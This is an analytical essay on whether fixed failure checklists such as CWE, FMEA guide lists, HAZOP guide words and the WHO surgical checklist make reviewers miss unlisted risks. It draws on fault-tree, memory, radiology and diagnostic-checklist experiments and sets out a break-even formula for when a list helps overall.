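# Whether fixed failure checklists blind reviewers to novel risks

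## What failure lists are and what it would mean for one to blind a reviewer

A failure list is a list, set before a review begins, of known hazards, faults or weaknesses. Reviewers use it to check things such as a computer program, a chemical plant or a written argument that an AI system is safe. The list reminds them of what earlier reviewers learned, often from accidents. The worry is that reviewers who are looking for the listed problems will look less hard for others.

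We can ask of any failure list whether it helps reviewers find more problems overall, and whether it makes them miss problems it doesn't name. The same list can do both, and then we have to weigh the gains against the losses to decide whether it was worth having. Below, listed failures are those the reviewer's list names, and unlisted failures are all the rest.

### Four lists in use

The American research organisation MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software and hardware weakness. One entry, *CWE-798*, covers hard-coded credentials, which are passwords or cryptographic keys that a programmer has written into the product itself. Its sample code includes a line of Java that connects to a database as the user "scott" with the password "tiger". Every copy of the program contains that password, and anyone who takes the program apart can read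 it. A reviewer who knows the entry only has to recognise the pattern. Version 5.0 of the catalogue, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Checking for each one would take almost 16 hours at one minute per weakness, so a list for a human reviewer has to be a selection.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method in which an analyst goes through a system component by component and asks how each one can fail and with what result. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the international standard for it, and IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) applies to hardware, software and processes that include human action. An older American military standard, *MIL-STD-1629A* (1980), has a short list inside the method. The analyst must consider at least these conditions for each item:

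- it operates too early
- it fails to operate when it should
- it operates intermittently
- it fails to stop when it should
- it loses its output or fails while running
- its output or capability is degraded
- "other unique failure conditions"

The last line is a catch-all category that covers everything the list does not name. The first six lines describe failures the analyst can picture. For a fuel pump, "fails to stop when it should" nearly describes a specific accident. The seventh allows the analyst to consider other failures but doesn't help in thinking of them.

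In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies a set of guide words to each part of a process. The seven basic ones in IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". For a pipe that should carry coolant into a reactor, the team might apply "reverse" to the flow and ask how coolant could run backwards. Someone then has to come up with a way for that to happen. IEC says the purpose of a guide word is "to stimulate imaginative thinking". The team may add further words, such as "early" and "late" for clock time or "before" and "after" for the order of steps, but it has to choose them before the examination starts. The guide words are therefore as fixed as the entries in CWE, but the failures the team can identify with them are not.

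The fourth example, from medicine, is the Surgical Safety Checklist, a single page that an operating team reads aloud at three points in an operation. WHO (2009) published a manual for it. WHO reports that the checklist has 19 items and that a majority of surgical providers worldwide now use it. For a typical item, "Is the site marked?", someone confirms that the surgeon has marked where to cut.

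### Answers, steps and open prompts

These four differ in what the user has to do, which affects how far a result about one applies to another.

A CWE entry describes a failure, and the reviewer's job is to recognise that failure if it is there. Most items on the surgical checklist are steps, such as counting sponges, that somebody confirms or does on the spot, so the team is not searching for an unknown flaw. A HAZOP guide word is an open prompt, meaning a question or word that makes the reviewer generate failures instead of recognising them on a list. A set of guide words is therefore not strictly a failure list, and IEC rejects the label "checklist HAZOP" for studies that work from lists of known hazards. Guide words belong here because they are the main alternative for someone who wants a structured review but fears that a failure list might blind the reviewer.

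Real documents mix these kinds. The six named conditions in *MIL-STD-1629A* lie somewhere between answers and prompts, since they are the same for every component but the analyst has to work out what each would mean for the component at hand. The surgical checklist is mostly steps, but it also includes open prompts. Before the first incision, the surgeon has to tell the team what the critical or non-routine steps will be, and the anaesthetist has to raise any concerns specific to the patient.

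The three kinds probably affect attention differently. A list of answers might fix the reviewer's idea of what a failure looks like, but it might also bring similar failures to mind. A list of steps makes up for forgetting and may have little effect on the search for new problems, because the task it supports never included one. An open prompt gives a direction without naming a specific failure, so reviewers have less to fixate on, although they can still neglect failures that its words don't suggest. These are guesses about mechanism that experiments have to settle, but they are reason enough to be careful with arguments like "checklists save lives in surgery, so safety reviewers should have a checklist".

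### Safety cases and defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Since 2024, they have attracted much interest as a way to argue that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is safe. The argument is usually a tree. The main claim is at the top, for instance that the system will not lead to a catastrophe. Narrower claims about particular hazards are below it, and the evidence, such as test results, is at the bottom.

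A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and offers as evidence that the model failed a test of laboratory knowledge. A defeater for the evidence would be that the scoring script marked correct answers as wrong. A defeater for the inference would be that the model took the test without internet search, which real users will have. A defeater for the claim itself would be that a novice has succeeded with the model's help.

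Reviewers of a safety case mostly look for defeaters, so it is natural to give them a list of the common ones, which is a kind of failure list. There is less agreement about what belongs on such a list for frontier AI than for a pump or a web server. Feakins and colleagues point out that it is still unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should identify.

### Omission and displacement

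People who say that a checklist "blinds" reviewers may mean either of two things.

An omission is a failure missing from the list, whatever effect the list has on the reviewer, and one can establish it by reading the list. CWE 5.0, for example, introduced an entry for mismatches between a hardware design's behavior in simulation and that of the finished circuit. MITRE credits a working group with turning "an identified coverage gap" into that entry. Anyone who worked from MITRE's *CWE List Version 4.20* a few months earlier was using a list without it. Every list has omissions, and good ones include a notice to that effect. WHO prints at the foot of its surgical checklist that it "is not intended to be comprehensive".

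Displacement means that a list causes a reviewer to find fewer unlisted failures than the same reviewer would find without it. A hardware engineer using the older CWE list may notice the simulation mismatch anyway, because good engineers look for such things. The list then has an omission but has caused no displacement. Displacement occurs if the engineer would have noticed the mismatch on an ordinary read-through, but missed it because they spent the afternoon working down the list and then stopped.

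Adding the missing entry fixes an omission, but it does not in itself reduce displacement and could increase it if a longer list takes up more of the reviewer's time.

Displacement is much harder to detect. Suppose reviewers with a list find 30% of the unlisted failures in a design. We can't tell whether the list displaced anything until we know what they would have found without it. If they would have found 40%, the list made them miss a quarter of the unlisted failures they would otherwise have caught, but if they would still have found 30%, it made no difference. The study therefore needs an unaided control, a comparison group that does the same review without a list, and it needs to score the unlisted failures separately.

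Many studies that look relevant lack one or the other:

- An accident report may establish that the cause of a disaster was on nobody's list. This is evidence of omission. Nobody knows whether the same reviewers would have foreseen the cause without the list.
- A trial may compare reviewers with and without a list but score only the failures that the list names. It measures the benefit and cannot see the cost.
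- A trial may report only the total number of failures found. The total can go up while detection of unlisted failures goes down.
- A trial may compare two lists, or a list and a HAZOP. If both displace to the same degree, the comparison comes out level.

Even with the right design, researchers can score only the unlisted failures they already know about, usually because they planted them or because a panel of experts agreed on them beforehand. These failures may be new to the reviewer, but drawing conclusions about truly novel risks will always require extrapolating from failures that somebody knew about.

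### Four outcomes to follow

Most studies count the failures people find, which may be listed or unlisted. Displacement concerns the number of unlisted failures found.

Two more measures concern what reviewers believe when they have finished. The first is how many failures, or how much risk, the reviewer thinks is still undiscovered. If a design has ten flaws and the reviewer finds six, four remain, and a researcher with an answer key can compare that number with the reviewer's estimate. The second is how confident the reviewer is that the review was thorough or that the system is safe.

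A reviewer might find just as many unlisted failures with a list as without one, yet think that fewer remain because every box is ticked. This is not displacement by the definition above, but it could still do harm, since the decision to approve a system depends on what the reviewer thinks is left as well as on what the reviewer found. The catch-all category matters for the same reason. "Other unique failure conditions" may stand for half of all the ways a component can fail or for almost none of them, and the analyst can't tell which from the wording.

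### When a list helps overall

Suppose that a list does displace. It may still be worth using, if it adds more on the listed failures than it takes away on the others. Three quantities decide this:

- *s* is the share of all failures in the system that are on the list.
- *g* is the gain, meaning the rise in the proportion of listed failures that reviewers find when they have the list.
- *l* is the loss, meaning the fall in the proportion of unlisted failures that they find.

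In a system with *N* failures, *sN* are listed, and the list adds *g* × *sN* to the number found. The other (1 − *s*)*N* are unlisted, and the list subtracts *l* × (1 − *s*)*N*. *N* cancels, and the list helps overall when

*s·g* > (1 − *s*)*·l*

The two sides are equal when *s* = *l* / (*g* + *l*), which is the break-even share.

Here is an invented example. Reviewers without a list find 40% of all flaws. With the list they find 65% of the listed flaws and 30% of the unlisted ones, so *g* = 0.25 and *l* = 0.10. The break-even share is 0.10 / 0.35, or about 29%. For a design with ten flaws, the average numbers found are:

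| Flaws on the list | Found without the list | Found with the list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 4.0 | 5.8 | +1.8 |
| 3 of 10 | 4.0 | 4.05 | +0.05 |
| 2 of 10 | 4.0 | 3.7 | −0.3 |

The reviewers and the displacement are the same in every row, so the verdict changes only because the list's coverage does. *s* therefore deserves as much attention as the psychology. It depends on the system as well as on the list. A list compiled from decades of pump failures probably covers most of what can go wrong with the next pump, but much less of what can go wrong with an unfamiliar process. *s* is also the quantity that a working reviewer is least able to observe, because calculating it means counting the failures that nobody has listed.

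The formula leaves out false alarms and the reviewer's time. More seriously, it counts every failure equally. If an unlisted failure is on average *w* times as bad as a listed one, the list reduces total harm only when *s·g* > *w*(1 − *s*)*·l*, and the break-even share rises to *wl* / (*g* + *wl*). With the numbers above, the break-even share rises from 29% to about 67% at *w* = 5. At *w* = 10 it reaches 80%, so the list that covered eight flaws out of ten no longer reduces total harm.

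*w* could be high because designers have already built defences against the failures everybody knows about and have none against a surprise. But it could also be below 1, since people who write lists tend to put the worst things on them. WHO, for example, designed its surgical checklist to address problems it called "common, deadly and preventable". If unlisted flaws are only half as bad as listed ones, the break-even share falls to about 17%, and even the list that covered two flaws out of ten comes out slightly ahead.

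## Laboratory experiments on memory, judgement and attention

A reviewer has to think of ways a system could fail, look for them, and judge how many remain undiscovered. Psychologists have studied versions of all three tasks, mostly with students and with material much simpler than a safety case. In the laboratory, experimenters can control what a checklist includes and omits, and can give the same task to people who have no list.

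### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches into its possible causes. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing branches. They used an event familiar to drivers, a car that fails to start. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein later described the instructions and results in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

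The complete tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a catch-all category, "All Other Problems". Students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and divided the delays among the headings on their tree. Of these students, 93 saw the complete tree, 29 saw one without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Every student's instructions included a warning that the named headings "probably don't cover all possibilities".

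Removing a branch from the tree doesn't stop cars from failing in that way, so its delays should move to the catch-all. Students with the complete tree assigned 19.5 delays to the starting system, 14.4 to ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to the catch-all, a total of 46.8. The 29 students who couldn't see the first three branches should therefore have assigned 46.8 delays to the catch-all, but they assigned 14.0.

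| Who, and which branches were missing | Catch-all with the complete tree | Where it should have gone | Where it went | Share of the missing delays transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 | 41% |

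The last column shows the actual rise in the catch-all as a share of the rise needed to account for the missing branches. In the top row, this is (14.0 − 7.8) / (46.8 − 7.8), or 16%.

The students assigned the rest of the missing delays to the branches still shown. In the group of 29, the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 percent and the fuel system's from 19.3 to 30.9 percent. If the students had forgotten the missing branches and scaled up the remaining shares to total 100 percent, they would have given 43.2 percent to the battery, 31.6 percent to fuel and 12.8 percent to the catch-all, which is very close to their actual estimates.

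The mechanics in the bottom row were professionals with about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as "almost as insensitive as lay persons" to the missing branches, which seems a little harsh. With the same branches missing, the mechanics transferred 41% to the catch-all and the students 16%. Simple scaling up would have put the mechanics' catch-all at 9.7, less than half of the 21.5 they gave. Experience apparently helped, but the 41% is a rough figure because only 13 mechanics saw the complete tree and 16 the pruned one. The mechanics still put about 23 of every 100 delays under the wrong heading.

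Garage mechanics are also close to a best case for intuitive judgement. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, gives conditions under which an engineer could become expert at judging reliability intuitively, including seeing a large and fair sample of earlier problems and learning the right answers to them. A mechanic sees many cars that won't start and usually finds out why, whereas someone who reviews a new kind of system has seen few like it and may wait years to learn whether the review was right.

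This experiment measures what people believe about the part of the problem that a list leaves out. It doesn't measure displacement, since nobody had to find a fault. It also compares one group's answers with another's rather than with repair statistics, so the students with the complete tree may have been wrong about batteries. But the groups can't all be right, because they answered the same question about the same cars.

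Slovic and colleagues also report a follow-up that replicated the result and matters more for the decision to approve a system. People who saw a pruned tree rated the overall likelihood of a starting failure, from any cause, lower than people who saw the complete tree did. An incomplete list may therefore lower a reader's estimate of the total risk as well as shift it between headings.

People's estimates also depended on how the tree was divided. They attributed about 30% more failures to a set of problems when it appeared as two branches than when it appeared as one. The amount of detail under each branch made little difference, and people could estimate how much trouble a branch would cause from its mention alone. Whoever writes a failure list therefore has some influence over how risky each area looks, because they choose how to group the problems.

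### Why the catch-all stays too small

The original explanation was availability, meaning that people judge an event to be likely if they can easily recall or imagine examples of it. The word "battery" brings dead batteries to mind, but "all other problems" brings up nothing in particular, so that category seems less likely.

Another possibility is that the headings are ambiguous. A loose cable between the battery and the starter motor could reasonably go under "battery" or "starting system". If the tree has no starting-system branch, a participant may file the cable under "battery", and the experimenter will count this as a failure to use the catch-all.

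The most charitable explanation is credibility, meaning that the students may have trusted whoever drew the tree to include the important causes. The instructions gave them some reason to, by describing the named branches as "major deficiencies". If this is why the catch-all stayed small, the students reasoned sensibly from misleading materials.

Dubé-Rioux and Russo favoured availability as the explanation in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988). Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, then tested all three explanations in one experiment. They varied the credibility of the cover story, and they separated thinking of causes from sorting them under headings so that they could observe the effects of availability and ambiguity independently. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse wherever the tree's designers couldn't remove that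 ambiguity. Credibility explained none of the underestimate, even though participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree looks like. This result counts against the effect being an artefact. Still, a list from a standards body probably has more authority than a laboratory cover story, and a working reviewer may rely on it more heavily.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose as a further explanation that people begin by giving every heading an equal share of the probability, then adjust towards what they believe but stop too soon, so their final answer depends on how many headings there are. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* gives an example. A person with no forecast who is asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week may start from two possibilities, yes and no, and so from one half. If the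 question draws attention to all seven days, the same person may start from one seventh.

For the car, dividing the delays equally would put about 14 under each heading with the complete tree and 25 with a pruned one. A student who started at 25 and adjusted too little towards 46.8 would end up between the two. All three groups with pruned trees put the catch-all below 25. Equal starting shares would have raised that figure, so something else must have lowered it, and availability is the obvious candidate. Fox and Clemen's explanation may matter more for lists with many headings, where an equal share for the catch-all is tiny. They found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis are still susceptible to it.

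If availability is the problem, it might help to have people think of specific causes that belong in the catch-all before they estimate it. Some evidence from search and rescue supports this. Researchers gave 32 men with experience of planning searches a scenario with a fictional lost person and a search area. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it.

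The planners were given the five scenarios, but a reviewer looking for what a list leaves out has to think of scenarios alone. Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that this can backfire. People who had to produce more reasons for a failure gave the catch-all a smaller share than people who had to produce fewer. They apparently took the difficulty of producing many reasons as a sign that few were left.

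Ofir found this pattern in people who knew relatively little about the subject. Those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. They were also less biased on the pruned tree, though they too failed to adjust completely. The remedy therefore looks more promising for experts. But an expert reviewing an unfamiliar technology may struggle to think of further ways it could fail and wrongly conclude that there are none.

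### Seeing some of a set and forgetting the rest

Thinking of the items missing from a list is a different task from estimating how much is missing. Memory researchers have studied it since the 1960s under the name part-list cuing. In these experiments, people learn a set of items and later try to recall them, and some of them get part of the set as a reminder. The reminder often makes them worse at recalling the rest.

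In the first experiment of *Self-paced part-list cuing* (Wallner and Bäuml, 2021), 144 students each studied 24 unrelated German nouns on a screen and then did arithmetic for two minutes. They then had two minutes to recall 12 of the nouns, with the first letter of each as a hint. A third of the students got no other help. Another third first read the other 12 nouns aloud and had them on the screen throughout. The last third could call up the same 12 nouns with a button whenever they liked. A second experiment, with new words and new students, let people call up the nouns four at a time.

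| Share of the 12 target words recalled | No other words shown | Other words shown at the start | Other words shown on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 49.5% | 37.3% | 46.9% |
| Second experiment | 51.9% | 42.4% | 52.5% |

In the first experiment, students who saw half the set at the start remembered about 12 percentage points less, a quarter below what they would otherwise have recalled. This experiment comes closest in this section to measuring displacement, because it has an unaided control and scores the unlisted items separately, if the words on the screen are taken to stand for listed failures and the target words for unlisted ones.

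Researchers have proposed several mechanisms. The visible words may keep coming to mind and get in the way of the others, or the mind may suppress the others while it attends to the visible ones. People may also plan an order of recall as they learn the words, which the visible words then disrupt. A checklist could disrupt a review in the same way. An engineer who would normally follow the coolant from inlet to outlet, thinking about each part on the way, would instead go through the plant in the list's order.

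Timing seems to matter. Students with the button waited about 50 seconds on average before pressing it. Wallner and Bäuml measured recall over time in another 48 students and calculated that by 50 seconds people had already recalled about 85% of the words they would eventually recall. A list that appears after that has little left to disrupt. This is one argument for having reviewers search on their own before they open the list, but the students with the button chose when to see it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a late list from the effect of having that choice. The late list didn't measurably improve recall either, even though it appeared when students were running out of words.

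This finding may not apply to failure lists, because the nouns were unrelated to each other and failures are related. An entry about a leaking pump seal might well make a reviewer think of valve seals. Lehmer and Bäuml (2018), in *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, report that the impairment also appears in semantic memory, which holds general knowledge rather than memories of particular occasions. This makes it more relevant to reviewers, who draw on years of general knowledge. But they also argue that showing part of a list triggers both helpful and harmful processes, so the net effect can vary.

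They also describe an older finding that bears on open prompts. When the items in a set fall into categories, people usually recall more if they are given the category names at the test. A name such as "fruit" guides the search without naming any particular fruit. HAZOP guide words work in a somewhat similar way, and it is at least plausible that they avoid the reduced recall that comes with a list of examples. The analogy is loose, since people don't organize their knowledge of chemical plants under headings such as "more" and "reverse".

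In either direction, the effect concerns things that people already know, since every target word had been on the students' screens a few minutes earlier. Imagining a failure that has never happened is a different task, and we can't learn from a word list whether examples make that task easier or harder for a reviewer.

### The breast mass that radiologists missed

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while one's attention is on another task. In the most famous demonstration, people count the passes in a ball game, and about half of them miss a person in a gorilla costume who walks through the middle of it. The gorilla is unrelated to the task, so Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, tested whether radiologists would notice something unexpected that was part of their job.

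Fifty radiologists, about half still in training, searched a series of chest scans and marked every lung nodule of at least 3 mm. The last scan also contained a 9.1 cm breast mass and enlarged lymph nodes. The experimenters had picked this scan because both were clearly visible at the display settings for lung screening. When asked afterwards whether the scan had shown signs of breast cancer, 33 radiologists (66%) said no. Fifteen (30%) missed the lymph nodes. The true miss rate for the mass may be slightly higher, because two of the 17 who reported it had also said they noticed no other medically relevant findings.

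Years of experience did not detectably affect who missed the mass. There was also no clear evidence that those who missed it had hurried or looked at less of the scan. Williams and colleagues suggest that location mattered, because the lymph nodes were inside the chest wall, near the nodules everyone was looking for, while the mass was outside it. If something similar happens in engineering reviews, reviewers are most likely to miss unlisted failures in parts of the system where the list gives them no reason to look.

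Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists, of whom only one (3%) missed the mass and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. They describe these radiologists as searching for a broader range of abnormalities. This is true, but the radiologists were also working from a list. They had to tick whichever of the following were present:

- lung nodules
- a breast mass
- lymphadenopathy, which is the medical term for the enlarged nodes
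- pneumonia
- pulmonary embolism
- no major findings

The instructions given to the 30 named several kinds of abnormality, including the breast mass, so for them the mass was a listed failure. The other group's instructions named only one kind, which wasn't the mass. The difference between 66% and 3% measures how much easier it is to find something that the instructions name, and is strong evidence that lists help with what is on them.

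The study is weaker evidence of displacement, because no group was simply asked to report anything abnormal. If 90% of radiologists would have seen the mass under that instruction, the nodule task caused most of the misses. If only 40% would have seen it, the task did very little harm, since 34% saw it anyway. The 90% figure seems closer to the truth for a mass 9 cm wide, but that is a guess. The two groups also worked under different conditions. The group of 50 marked nodules on six test scans in a laboratory, while the group of 30 looked at two scans on their own computers. The results for the mass also come from a single patient's scan.

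Williams and colleagues still recommend interventions such as checklists, arguing that these help people attend to one task at a time. Their experiment doesn't test that recommendation, but another one comes close.

### A checklist for visual search

Vision researchers have built a laboratory version of the radiologist's search for both well-defined and vaguer targets. Each participant memorises three pictures, such as a photograph of a particular mug, and the names of three categories, such as "animals" or "furniture", then searches displays of up to 12 objects for any of the six targets. The pictures stand for the disease the doctor suspects, and the categories stand for incidental findings, which are any other abnormalities a radiologist is supposed to report.

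In the basic version, 12 people missed about 30% of the objects in the target categories. When the experimenters drew a red box around a single object and asked whether it was a target, people were right about 98% of the time, so they hadn't forgotten the categories or had trouble recognising the objects. Regular reminders like this didn't reduce the misses in the ordinary displays.

The experimenters next asked people two questions about each display, first whether any of the specific pictures was present and then whether anything from the categories was. This didn't help either, and people missed 35% of the category targets. They answered the second question about a second after the first, which suggests that they reported what they had already noticed and barely looked again. This ought to worry anyone who relies on a catch-all line at the bottom of a list, because the second question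 was also meant to make people consider everything else.

In the last version, a checklist beside the display showed all six targets, and people had to click "yes" or "no" for each before continuing. The miss rate for category targets fell to about 18%. Each display took about 8.5 seconds, compared with roughly three seconds for the two questions. Some of the extra time went on moving the mouse, since each display needed at least seven clicks, but the experimenters thought the checklist probably also made people search more.

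The improvement may not be due entirely to the checklist. At least one target was present in 70% of the displays in this version, against 50% in the others, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In earlier work with the same kind of task but no checklist, misses of category targets fell from about 37% to 23% when the experimenters made those targets as common as the specific ones.

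The experiment supports using a checklist that requires an answer on every line. A general instruction to look for other things had no comparable benefit. However, every possible target was on the checklist, so the experiment could measure the benefit of listing targets but not whether a list makes people miss unlisted ones. The added time also limits how far the method can be extended, because six entries nearly tripled the time per display and a real scan has far more than six possible incidental findings.

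### From these tasks to a professional review

Strigini, who researches the reliability of computer systems, argues that experiments with students and simple puzzles can't establish how well a given expert will do at a given task, but can serve as counterexamples to the claim that human intuition about risk is generally trustworthy. Someone who wants to rely on a reviewer's feeling that a list is complete therefore has to show why this reviewer should be trusted with this kind of system.

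Strigini's account of how experts check for completeness suggests that their judgement is more reliable for familiar systems than for new ones. Experts are fairly good at finding errors because they recognise cues they have met before. An engineer who judges that a fault tree is complete probably relies on having seen complete and incomplete trees for similar systems, and on knowing what people tend to leave out. This can work well for familiar equipment such as pumps. With a new technology, the engineer has no earlier trees for comparison, so a tree with half its branches missing may look normal.

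The sizes of these effects are much less likely than their direction to carry over to real reviews. The radiologists' gain of about 63 percentage points and the word-list loss of about 12 come from different people doing different tasks, so combining them in the formula for when a list helps overall would be unreliable. It would give a break-even share of 16%, which would make almost any decent list seem worth having. The students had two minutes to recall words they had no reason to care about. A reviewer may have weeks, can look at the system afresh the next day, and can talk to colleagues who noticed something else, all of which might shrink the loss. The loss might instead grow if the reviewer spends those weeks working through a list of several hundred entries, which no student in these experiments had to do.

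Experiments on doctors and auditors come closer to the conditions of a real review.

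## Experiments with checklists in medical diagnosis and financial audit

A differential diagnosis is the set of diseases that could explain a patient's complaint. A differential diagnosis checklist lists those diseases for one complaint, such as shortness of breath, so that a doctor under pressure doesn't overlook one. It is a failure checklist with diseases in place of faults. Researchers can leave the correct disease off the list to test whether doctors using it still consider diseases it doesn't include.

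### Seventeen diagnoses for breathless patients

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, ran this experiment with 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients on a computer. All six patients were short of breath, and one actor played them in 30-second videos, with make-up and symptoms to suit each disease. Students could order as many of 30 tests as they wanted, such as a chest X-ray or an electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity), and had to interpret the results. They then typed in a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 10 to 100. Three specialists who didn't know which group a student belonged to marked each diagnosis right or wrong.

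Thirty students, chosen at random as the control group, worked unaided and gave only a final diagnosis. Another 31 were prompted to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them before deciding. The remaining 29 received the same prompt and an alphabetical list of 17 diagnoses. One version of the list included the right diagnoses for patients 1 to 3 only, and the other for patients 4 to 6 only, so each student's list included the right diagnosis for half of the patients. The instructions warned that the list might not contain the right diagnosis.

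| | No list | Prompt only | List without the answer | List with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases diagnosed | 180 | 186 | 87 | 87 |
| Final diagnosis right | 49% | 53% | 43% | 75% |
| Right disease in the student's own notes | no notes | 69% | 66% | 89% |
| Average confidence (10 to 100) | 59 | 65 | 68 | 73 |
| Average time per case | 2 min 59 s | 3 min 28 s | 4 min 20 s | 3 min 52 s |

The raw figures show a gain of 26 percentage points when the disease was on the list and a loss of 6 when it wasn't. Using a statistical model that allows for the difficulty of each case, Kämmer and colleagues estimated the gain at 23 points, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 11 to 34. They estimated the loss at 3 points, with an interval from a loss of 15 to a gain of 9.

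So only the gain is well established. But the experiment was far too small to detect a loss of this size, because the researchers had planned it to detect a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 49% to 43%, they would have needed roughly 1,100 cases in each group, even if we treat every case as independent. The lack of a significant loss is therefore weak evidence that the list was harmless.

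The students with a list also had the prompt, so the students who had only the prompt are in principle the better baseline for the effect of the list itself. Measured against their 53%, the raw loss is 10 points. Some of that loss may come from differences between the groups, since the prompt-only group had scored 61% on a test of medical knowledge beforehand and the other two groups 57%.

### Thinking of a disease and settling on it

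When the disease was unlisted, 66% of the students' notes still included it, compared with 69% in the prompt group, so the list apparently did little to stop students from thinking of other diseases. In the word-list experiments, by contrast, seeing half of a set made people noticeably worse at recalling the rest. One plausible reason for the difference is that the students had other reminders. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray suggests pneumonia whether or not the list includes it.

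The groups differed more in how often students kept a correct diagnosis from their notes as their final answer. Assuming students nearly always chose from their own notes, those in the prompt group settled on the right disease in about 77% of the cases in which they had written it down, compared with about 65% for those given a list that lacked the answer. Students may have trusted a printed diagnosis more than one they had thought of themselves, though the numbers are small enough that chance could also explain the difference. If the pattern is real, giving reviewers a reason to take their own unlisted ideas seriously would counter displacement better than helping them think of more.

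The diagnosis task may also exaggerate this kind of loss. Each simulated patient had one disease and each student could give only one final answer, so a student who chose a listed disease could not also name an unlisted one. A safety reviewer who suspects two flaws can report both.

Confidence rose whether or not the list contained the right disease. Students whose list lacked it rated their confidence 9 points higher than the control group did, even though slightly fewer of them were right. Most of that increase may have come from the prompt to write down and rank their ideas, since students who did only that were 6 points more confident than the control group. We can't statistically rule out that the prompt had no effect, so we can't say precisely how much of the increase came from the prompt and how much from the list.

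Students with an unhelpful list also spent 81 seconds longer on a case than the control group, which had no list, and ordered about the same number of tests. They could take the extra time because they decided for themselves when to stop. Reviewers with a fixed number of hours would have to take that time from something else, possibly from the open-ended part of the search, and the loss might then be larger than it was in this experiment.

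### How much of the problem the list has to cover

We can put these results into the formula for when a list helps overall, with *s* as the share of patients whose disease is on the list. The raw means give a gain of 0.26 and a loss of 0.06, and the list breaks even at 0.06 / 0.32, or about 19%. Other reasonable readings of the same data give very different answers:

| Figures used | Gain | Loss | Break-even share |
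|---|---|---|---|
| Raw means, compared with no list | 0.26 | 0.06 | 19% |
| Raw means, compared with the prompt alone | 0.22 | 0.10 | 31% |
| Model estimates | 0.23 | 0.03 | 12% |
| Model, with the largest loss in its interval | 0.23 | 0.15 | 39% |
| Model, with the largest loss and the smallest gain | 0.11 | 0.15 | 58% |
| Model, with the smallest loss in its interval | 0.23 | −0.09 | none: the list always helps |

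The fifth row is a pessimistic extreme, but it isn't absurd. The experiment measures both the gain and the loss against the same 30 control students, so if they happened to do unusually well, it would understate the gain and overstate the loss.

The list in the experiment covered half of the patients. Students who used it were right 59% of the time on average, more often than students in the control group or those given the prompt. A real list of 17 causes of breathlessness probably covers well over half of emergency patients with that complaint, so under nearly all of these readings a hospital would get more diagnoses right with the list than without it. The benefit is much less clear for a list that covers a fifth or a third of what can go wrong, which might be a fair guess for some new technologies.

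These findings all come from students diagnosing textbook cases of common diseases. Experienced doctors may need the checklist less and be more willing to overrule it.

### Other trials of diagnostic checklists

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has compiled the results of other trials. Some tested checklists of diseases or features to look for, while others tested checklists of general advice about reasoning, such as slowing down and guarding against particular biases.

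Checklists of things to look for often helped, but not always. In a trial by Sibbald and colleagues (2013), cardiology trainees made an average of 0.39 errors with a checklist for reading ECGs and 1.04 without it. In 2019, Sibbald and colleagues compared an ECG checklist, a checklist of advice against biases, and no checklist. This study also included trainees in general internal medicine, and it found no overall difference. A checklist for chest X-rays raised the share of abnormalities that medical students detected from 42% to 50%. A checklist for examining the heart raised doctors' accuracy from 46% to 51%, but only when they could gather more information while using it. The only trial in real clinics that AHRQ lists tested a differential diagnosis checklist with primary care physicians and found no significant benefit.

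None of the three trials that included general advice found a significant benefit from it. In one, Shimizu and colleagues (2013) found that a list of diseases improved students' diagnoses, especially in difficult cases, while a general checklist against bias had no measurable effect. The prompt in the Berlin experiment also had no clear effect on accuracy. Telling people to consider alternatives seems to do little unless they are also told what kind of alternative to look for. A HAZOP guide word such as "reverse" does tell reviewers what kind of deviation to look for, so these trials shouldn't count against guide words.

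AHRQ's table gives only overall scores for accuracy or errors, so a loss on unlisted diseases could be hidden inside any of these results.

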